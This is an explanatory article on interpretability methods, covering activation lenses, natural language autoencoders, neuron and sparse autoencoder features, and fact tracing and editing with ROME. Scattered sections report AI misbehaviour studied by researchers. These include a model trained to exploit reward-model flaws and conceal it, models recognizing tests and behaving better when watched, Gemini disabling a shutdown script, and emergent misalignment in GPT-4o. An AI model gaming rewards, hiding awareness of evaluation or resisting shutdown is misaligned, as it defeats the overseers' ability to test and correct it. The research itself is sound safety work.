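Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another in the model's activations. The Jacobian lens gives each word in the vocabulary a direction. They measured how strongly the activation pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, exchanged the two amounts, left the rest of the activation unchanged and let the model continue. The answer changed from "8" to "6". Over 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

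Swapping the hidden step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model computes the answer from the animal. If the "ant" direction simply contained a bit of "6", swapping the hidden step would insert the answer directly, and both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Another experiment separates presence from use more sharply. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages in Spanish and set it different tasks. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all of them. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed the question:

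| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Correct | Still correct |

The model needs information about the language to continue the passage, but it must get that information from somewhere other than the direction the lens reads. An observer with only the readouts would have seen "Spanish" in all four tasks and might have assumed that it played the same part in each.

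The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readouts, so an empty readout is poor evidence that the model lacks it. When the model continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke its own lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readouts. When asked how long the lines were, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions.

The size of one part of an activation does not indicate how much it affects the model's answer. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a typical activation pattern for each hidden concept without using the lens, then split it into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part usually accounted for only 10% to 15% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder.

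Sometimes a model's final answer is worse than the one that can be read from its earlier layers. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels. When they read each layer's prediction with the tuned lens, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one.

### From activations to sentences

Word lists are hard to read when a concept takes several words to express. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper from Anthropic published in May, have a language model describe the activation in ordinary prose. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study:

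1. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token in its prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation $\hat h$ is close to the original *h*. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar h$ is the average activation:

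$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

A score of 0 means a system does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it makes a perfect copy. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Text can score well without being true or even readable. The verbalizer wrote nonsense without preparation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus saw only the original passages, not the activations, and guessed what a language model would be processing at that point in the text. The verbalizer's fluent style comes from these summaries.

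Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text rather than in a private code that the two copies might have developed. On five tests where the researchers knew in advance what an activation should contain, the explanations became more informative during training. Some of the gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on one test with Claude Opus 4.6.

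### What the audits found

The method has helped Anthropic find faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian even before the question mentioned vodka, the only plausible cue. This made the team suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

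A more controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, and to hide this. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. AI agents then investigated the model. Agents with the verbalizer could identify the underlying cause of its behavior without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a fixed set of features, didn't reliably help.

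This result is less general than it appears. When the agents could search the pretraining data, which included invented documents about the flaws, searching worked well and the verbalizer added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered. The output of a verbalizer trained two-thirds of the way up the network often mentioned individual quirks but never the reward models behind them.

The team also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized safety and ability tests as tests. They sampled 50 positions from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 explanations referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned in its written output that it was being tested. These percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they depend heavily on the number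 of positions sampled.

### Can an explanation be fluent and wrong?

Explanations generated from a model's intermediate layers can make false claims about the text the model is reading, and often do. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

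The training method allows such errors. A description with the right dynasty but the wrong king may still lead to nearly the right activation, so the penalty for the wrong name is small. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

Claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighboring positions were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

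All of these checks concern claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. Claims about what the model is computing are more interesting but can't be checked this way, and the best available test is again to intervene. In one experiment, the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. The researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers earned a penalty, rebuilt activations from the original and edited explanations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at a single token. Odd answers became more common than with a random change of the same kind. That supports the explanation, although the original behavior was fragile and didn't seem to reappear when the team tried the prompt through Anthropic's public interface.

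## Can neurons and features be given meanings one by one?

A natural language autoencoder describes a whole activation at once. An older plan is to divide the model into small parts and find out what each one stands for, so that researchers can look up the active parts like words in a dictionary. MLP neurons are the obvious place to start because the model is already divided into them.

### GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2 XL

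GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, too many for people to label by hand. In May 2023 OpenAI published explanations that GPT-4 had written for all of them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, took each neuron through three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages in which the neuron was very active, with the activation at each token given on a scale from 0 to 10. It writes a short explanation, such as "names of flowers".
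2. GPT-4 then gets only the explanation and some passages, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. This is the simulation.
3. A program compares the simulated activations $s_t$ with the real ones $a_t$.

The score is the correlation between the two:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)(a_t - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2 \sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}}$$

Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words of "she picked a red tulip" are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9. Given the explanation "names of flowers", GPT-4 might predict 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, which scores .99. Given "colors", it might predict 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, which scores −.14.

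Only about 1.7% of neurons had explanations that scored above .7, the level at which an explanation accounts for roughly half of the variation in a neuron's activity (.7² = .49). OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that people wrote better ones than GPT-4. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanation, and when a more capable model wrote the explanations. They also rose when the team trained the model under study with a different activation function, so part of the problem was GPT-2's design.

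A low score can mean that the neuron responds to many unrelated things, that GPT-4 missed a pattern, or that the simulation failed even though the explanation was right. OpenAI also suggested that some neurons may represent concepts people have no words for.

A high score can mislead too, because it shows only that the explanation predicts when the neuron is active. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the explanation "periods" would score equally well in both cases.

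*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applies two stricter tests to these explanations. The first checks whether the neuron activates on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. The explanation "names of flowers" fails if the neuron doesn't activate on orchids, or if it activates on paint. The second test changes the neuron's activation and checks whether the model then behaves as if the concept had changed. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the explanations implied. The high error rates are stronger evidence against the explanations than the weak causal effects are. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, and changing one of them may do little even if its label is correct, because others can do the same job.

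### More concepts than neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the theory that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and keeping the directions nearly perpendicular. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that people often treat the two words as synonyms, although polysemanticity is something researchers observe and superposition is a proposed cause. Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition, for example in a network that has no more concepts than neurons but whose concept directions, though perpendicular to each other, don't line up with the neurons.

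A 768-dimensional space can have at most 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more that are almost perpendicular. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx .04$.

A toy network with two neurons and three concepts shows what the network gains and what it pays. Each concept's direction is 120 degrees from the other two:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
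|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Question | −.5 | .87 |
| Computer code | −.5 | −.87 |

The network reads a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction. A French text gives 1 for "French" and −.5 for the other two concepts, and the network can set negative readings to zero. For a question in French, the activation is the sum of the two directions, (.5, .87). "French" and "question" then both read .5 instead of 1, because each interferes with the other.

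If each concept independently appears in 1% of texts, two or more of them occur together in only about 3 texts out of 10,000, so the interference does little harm to the network's performance. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* says that real networks can also avoid a loss in performance if most concepts are rarely active. But the toy network is hard to interpret one neuron at a time, because neuron 2 responds positively to questions and negatively to code, two unrelated concepts.

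### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are directions, researchers can try to find the directions and ignore the neurons. They do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few features in a large dictionary. OpenAI's version works like this:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b)\big) \qquad\qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\, z + b$$

Here *x* is an activation vector from the model, such as the residual stream at one position. The encoder $W_{enc}$ computes one number for every feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder $W_{dec}$ holds one direction per feature, and the copy $\hat x$ is the weighted sum of the directions that remain, plus a constant *b*. Training adjusts $W_{enc}$, $W_{dec}$ and *b* to reduce the squared error $\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2$, without using any labels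 for concepts.

Many earlier versions had no fixed *k* and instead added a penalty for active features:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Either way, the researcher has to trade accuracy against sparsity. For example, if the dictionary contains the toy network's three directions, an autoencoder with *k* = 2 can copy the activation (.5, .87), the question in French, exactly as "French" plus "question". With *k* = 1, its closest copy is half of either "French" or "question", which leaves a squared error of .75, compared with the activation's squared length of 1. A higher *k* gives a better copy but a longer list to read, and there is no agreed point at which to stop raising it. A list of thousands of active features would be little easier to understand than the original numbers.

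The features still need labels. A person or a language model reads the texts in which a feature is most active and writes a label for it, as GPT-4 did for neurons, and the label can be wrong in the same ways.

### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (June 2024) applies the method to GPT-2 small and to GPT-4, a closed model. The largest autoencoder found 16 million features in GPT-4. OpenAI released the GPT-2 small autoencoders in full, so anyone can rerun that part of the work. For GPT-4, it released a viewer that shows selected features.

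One of the features is labeled "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed". Its example passages include one about software systems all having "warts" and one about churches that are not free from human corruption. In a third, the writer exclaims "What perfection!" about an image without blur. The label may therefore be too narrow, and the feature might have to do with measuring things against perfection, but the passages alone aren't enough to tell.

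OpenAI acknowledged that many features were hard to interpret. Some activated with no clear pattern, and others sometimes activated on text unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to represent. The team also had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid.

The reconstruction also lost a good deal. When the team replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's copies, the model's performance fell to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computation. OpenAI could make this comparison because it knows how GPT-4's loss falls as training computation grows. The copies therefore lacked something in GPT-4's activations that matters for its predictions, and a researcher who read only the features would miss it.

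A larger dictionary would recover more, but OpenAI estimated that mapping all the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of features. Even 16 million are too many for people to check, since at one minute each they would take one person about 133 working years. A complete list would still describe only one point in the network, without showing how GPT-4 computes the features or what later layers do with them.

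### A harmful persona in GPT-4o

Early in 2025, researchers noticed that GPT-4o, after further training on code with hidden security flaws, sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used the model's features to look for the cause.

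They trained copies of GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as incorrect health advice, and found that this too made the model behave badly in general. They then ran the original and retrained models on the same prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features had become more active. In ordinary text, one of these features was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The team called it the "toxic persona" feature.

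They then tested whether the feature affected the model's answers. Adding the feature's direction to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations made such answers rarer. Further training on a few hundred good answers also largely reversed the misalignment.

This is much better evidence than a label alone, because the researchers changed the activation and the behavior changed too. It also suggests that narrow training had such broad effects because it raised the activity of a pattern GPT-4o already had for unpleasant characters, which would affect its answers on every subject. But the team picked out only a few features, by comparing two models, so the result doesn't show that the other features in the dictionary have equally clear meanings.

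### Criticism of sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder can find features that look meaningful in a network that has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Automated explanations of the features scored about as well as those for trained transformers. This is likely because a random network still carries information about which token it has just read, so a feature that responds to "dog" is easy to find and label. The random networks' features tended to be simple ones like this. A good average score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

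The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In the toy example, a larger dictionary could add a fourth direction at (.5, .87) for "question in French". The autoencoder could then copy that activation with one feature instead of two, so training for sparsity would favor the combined feature, even though the network built the activation from two separate concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports real cases in GPT-2 small. A second autoencoder, trained on the feature directions of the first, split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany". If a larger dictionary has "Einstein" and a smaller one has only the parts, neither is clearly the set of concepts that the model itself uses.

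The most damaging result for practical use was that simpler tools often worked as well as sparse autoencoders or better. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reviews a year in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked mainly on sparse autoencoders. The team had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one trained on the raw activations, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing specific knowledge from a model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of classifier on 113 datasets and found that adding the feature-based ones brought no consistent gain.

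Nanda and colleagues also blame the way the field measured progress. Researchers competed to make better copies with fewer active features, but nobody knew how good a copy had to be to be useful. Nanda and colleagues still rate autoencoders highly for finding things no one had thought to look for, such as features that distinguish people and places the model knows about from those it doesn't, and evidence of a goal that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. They think that once a researcher knows what to look for, it is usually better to collect examples of it and study it directly.

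### The return to neurons

If a trained dictionary is incomplete and partly arbitrary, the model's own neurons may be a reasonable alternative. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. They used neurons to trace how a model produces particular outputs.

The largest claims came in the autumn from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In October Nick Cammarata, who had started the GPT-2 XL project at OpenAI, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. In one famous example, a car detector in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 seemed to spread its signal over a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and the other researchers thought the network was storing "car" there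 for later neurons to read. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He also retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first responds to one thing and later to related things as well. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated.

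In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. GPT-2's neurons can hardly go below zero, but most recent models use a different kind, called SwiGLU:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(v) = \frac{v}{1 + e^{-v}}$$

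The vector *g* acts as a gate. When $g \cdot x$ is far below zero, the neuron is practically off. When the gate is open, $u \cdot x$ determines the activation's sign. The neuron multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation adds the reverse of that vector and can serve a different purpose.

The 1.7% figure is the share of GPT-2 XL's neurons whose explanations scored above a fixed threshold, while the 90% figure is a judgment about the functions of neurons in a much newer model, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much neurons have improved. Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single function.

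### What Goodfire measured

In the more exact companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model like OpenAI's gpt-oss. They first asked how many neurons the model needs at once. In each layer, the experts that the router chooses for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the 320 with the strongest activations and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

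This result is promising, but it is hard to compare with the loss from GPT-4's autoencoder. Loss falls slowly as training computation grows, so even a 2.9% rise may be equivalent to a sizable cut in that computation.

For each neuron, Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive it when it is strongly active and which later ones use its output. They grouped activations that seem to serve the same function into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

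Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. The team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to decide whether the neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The team switched the neuron off and put simulated activations in its place, based on the description. This undid 73% of the damage that it was possible to undo.
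- Text written from the description made neurons respond more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the description "Colorado" would distinguish most of a Colorado neuron's passages from random text even if the neuron responded only to the state's sports teams. A harder test would use passages about Utah instead of random text. The 73% is better evidence because the simulated activations have to be about right at each token and work in place of the real ones when the model runs. GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL did not have to meet that standard for their main score. However, the 73% covers only strong activations, where the descriptions are most precise.

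### Objections to the new claims

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. A group that writes as inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 open models, and reported the results on November 28 in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). It held the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

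| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A test that selects neurons by the strength of their activations keeps 21.5% of those in the largest Gemma 3 model, down from 37.9% in the smallest. But the largest model still uses 286,000 neurons to predict one token, nearly as many as GPT-2 XL has in total. That number matters more than the percentage to a person trying to understand the prediction. Most of these neurons may have only a tiny effect, but activation strength doesn't show which ones.

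inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out part of the network. Besides the experts that the router selects, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always on, and Goodfire left it untouched. If one counts its neurons as kept, the share rises to about 18%. If one ranks all the active neurons together and keeps the strongest, the model needs 12%. That is still sparse, and lower than the share for any size of Gemma 3 in the study.

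Neurons in an expert may look specialized because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

It is also unknown how far any of this applies to closed models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong user testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work but points out that outsiders can't check it on models with secret architectures. At least some of it probably carries over, but only OpenAI could check this for GPT-4 and its successors.

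One weakness of recursive generalization is that a determined reader can find some connection between almost any two uses of a neuron. Watching the neuron during training guards against this by showing whether one use really grew out of the other, but it requires copies of the model saved during training, which many developers don't release.

### Looking at what a neuron adds

Most earlier work, including OpenAI's in 2023, labeled a neuron by the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic instead applied the Jacobian lens to each neuron's output vector to see which words the neuron makes more likely.

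One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This is surprising because Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens partly to correct for changes in coordinates between layers. The 1% estimate calls for some caution because the Jacobian lens can only show concepts that have a single token.

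Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests neurons on safety tasks. The two researchers selected neurons that should respond to harmful text and used them as detectors, without training or labeled examples. The neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They were about as good as trained methods for steering, which means changing a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. They also helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in a model. Sparse autoencoders also usually do worse than plain classifiers when labeled examples are available, but neurons take much less compute to use because they are already part of the model.

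### Should anyone try to decompose a whole model?

By the end of 2025, many researchers doubted that naming all the parts of a model was a sensible goal. On December 1, Nanda and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety, sets a measurable task for each, and tries the simplest methods first.

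Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misconduct rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become good at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of the model, and sparse autoencoders didn't produce a better direction than the simple method they used. At DeepMind, Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, and they didn't need its activations. From its written reasoning, the model seemed to be confused by conflicting instructions, and it always complied once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority.

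Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoders, makes a personal case for the larger goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares full understanding to using a proper debugger, and partial methods to finding a bug with print statements, each of which reveals a little and may mislead. He also argues that a fix is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of. He sees this as a reason to value rigor more, and suggests starting with a model the size of the first GPT.

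One reader of Gao's post replied that fully understanding a model is impossible even in principle, because a model takes in much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of that in mind. The reader added that no one can answer even a single question about the model with certainty, because some unexamined part might overturn the answer. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than today, the reader wrote, the ambitious program is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. The two aims do seem similar in that case, but the two camps would still spend their time differently.

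Anthropic made a similar shift a year after DeepMind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now favors work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other systems have done harmful things, including cyberattacks on real targets, and people need to know why. Another is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, with Lindsey citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as recent examples, so reading what models write may catch fewer faults.

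Goodfire's researchers draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same years. Cammarata thinks a mistaken theory led the field to stop studying networks directly, and that it can now resume, using AI agents to run the experiments. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, a full decomposition would need no second network and leave no reconstruction error, avoiding two of the main objections to sparse autoencoders.

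Gao proposes measuring progress by replacing a model's activations with ones simulated from the explanations, then checking whether the model still works as well. Goodfire's simulations recovered 73% of the restorable damage for single neurons at high activation. Simulating every neuron at once would be far harder, because errors that hardly matter in one neuron could add up over hundreds of thousands.

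## Where does a GPT model store a fact?

GPT-2 XL continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so it must come from the model's weights. Researchers usually use activation patching to look for the weights responsible. They run the model on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

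Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used the method on GPT-2 to study gender bias. They compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" after two prompts:

| Prompt | "he" | "she" | Ratio of "he" to "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6. To find how much of it passes through one component *z*, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave *z* the value it has for "man":

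$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{\text{ratio}(\text{nurse},\; z \text{ from man})}{\text{ratio}(\text{nurse})} - 1$$

If patching one component doubled the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, its indirect effect would be 1. The idea of an indirect effect comes from statistics. For example, a drug may help patients directly but also give them headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches has its own effects. Researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but they can run GPT-2 on the same sentence with and without the patch.

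To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues took sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and changed "she" to "he". In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and the first six they selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect.

### Tracing one fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, adapted the method to facts and called it causal tracing. It replaces the second prompt with a damaged copy of the first:

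1. Run "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all the activations.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the embeddings' standard deviation, so the model loses most of its information about the subject and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation at one position and layer, and let the model continue from there.

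The indirect effect of that activation is the amount of probability it brings back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

This prompt has seven tokens and GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so there are 336 places to restore. Meng and colleagues repeated each test with ten samples of noise, which makes 3,360 runs for one fact.

They traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. On average, noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring an activation near the top of the network at the prompt's last token brought much of it back, as one would expect, because the model makes its prediction there. The surprise was a second site, in the middle layers at the subject's last token, here the "le" of "Needle". Restoring the residual stream there after layer 15 brought back 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half the loss. (Figures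 in the appendix imply a smaller gain, of about 6.5 points.)

Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention layers recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. When they held the MLP outputs at the subject's last token to their noisy values, restoring early activations lost its effect. The early layers therefore seem to work by supplying input to the middle MLP layers.

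They therefore proposed that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. The average pattern also appeared in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, but individual facts can differ from it. The decisive token was "Windows" for the fact of who makes Windows Media Player, and "Mitsubishi" for where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters.

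### How the causal mask helps

The causal mask makes the second site much easier to interpret. GPT-2 computes its activations at "le" without access to "is in downtown", so they would be the same if the rest of the sentence were about the tower's height or its architect. Restoring an activation at "le" therefore restores information about the subject, not an answer computed from the whole prompt.

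In BERT, a strong effect at "le" might mean that the model stores facts about the Needle there, or that an earlier layer combined the subject with the question and left the result at "le". GPT-2's causal mask rules out the second possibility.

### Editing a fact with ROME

If the middle MLP layers store facts, editing one layer's weights should change a fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats an MLP layer's second matrix, *W*, as a memory. The neuron activations at the subject's last token are the key, *k*, and the layer's output *Wk* is the value stored under that key.

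To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes a key $k_*$ for the subject, averaged over 50 random texts that end in its name. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it continues "The Space Needle is a". Finally it changes the matrix:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$, so the matrix now stores the new fact. The matrix *C* records which keys are common in ordinary text, here Wikipedia, and including it changes the other stored values as little as possible. "Rank-one" means the whole change is one column of numbers times one row, so in GPT-2 XL, 8,000 numbers determine the change to a matrix of 10 million.

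Meng and colleagues built a dataset of false facts, CounterFact, to measure success. They checked whether the new answer became more probable than the old one, whether this still held when they reworded the prompt, and whether similar subjects kept their correct answers. These are the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, in percent:

| Method | New answer wins | Also when reworded | Similar subjects still correct |
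|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Retraining one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Retraining with a limit on changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The knowledge-neuron method, which Dai and others developed on BERT, uses gradients to pick a few neurons for each fact and edits only those. ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns, but it still doesn't give the model a consistent belief. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves the reverse, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", unchanged.

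The three scores compare the probabilities of two answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains a related weakness in many tests of editing, called teacher forcing. The tester includes the correct answer in the input, and the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. If the new answer is "New York City", a model that would have written "Los Angeles" still gets credit for "City", because the test has already given it "New York". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every editing method it tested did worse when the model had to continue from its own tokens, and the weaker methods lost the most.

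### Does tracing show where to edit?

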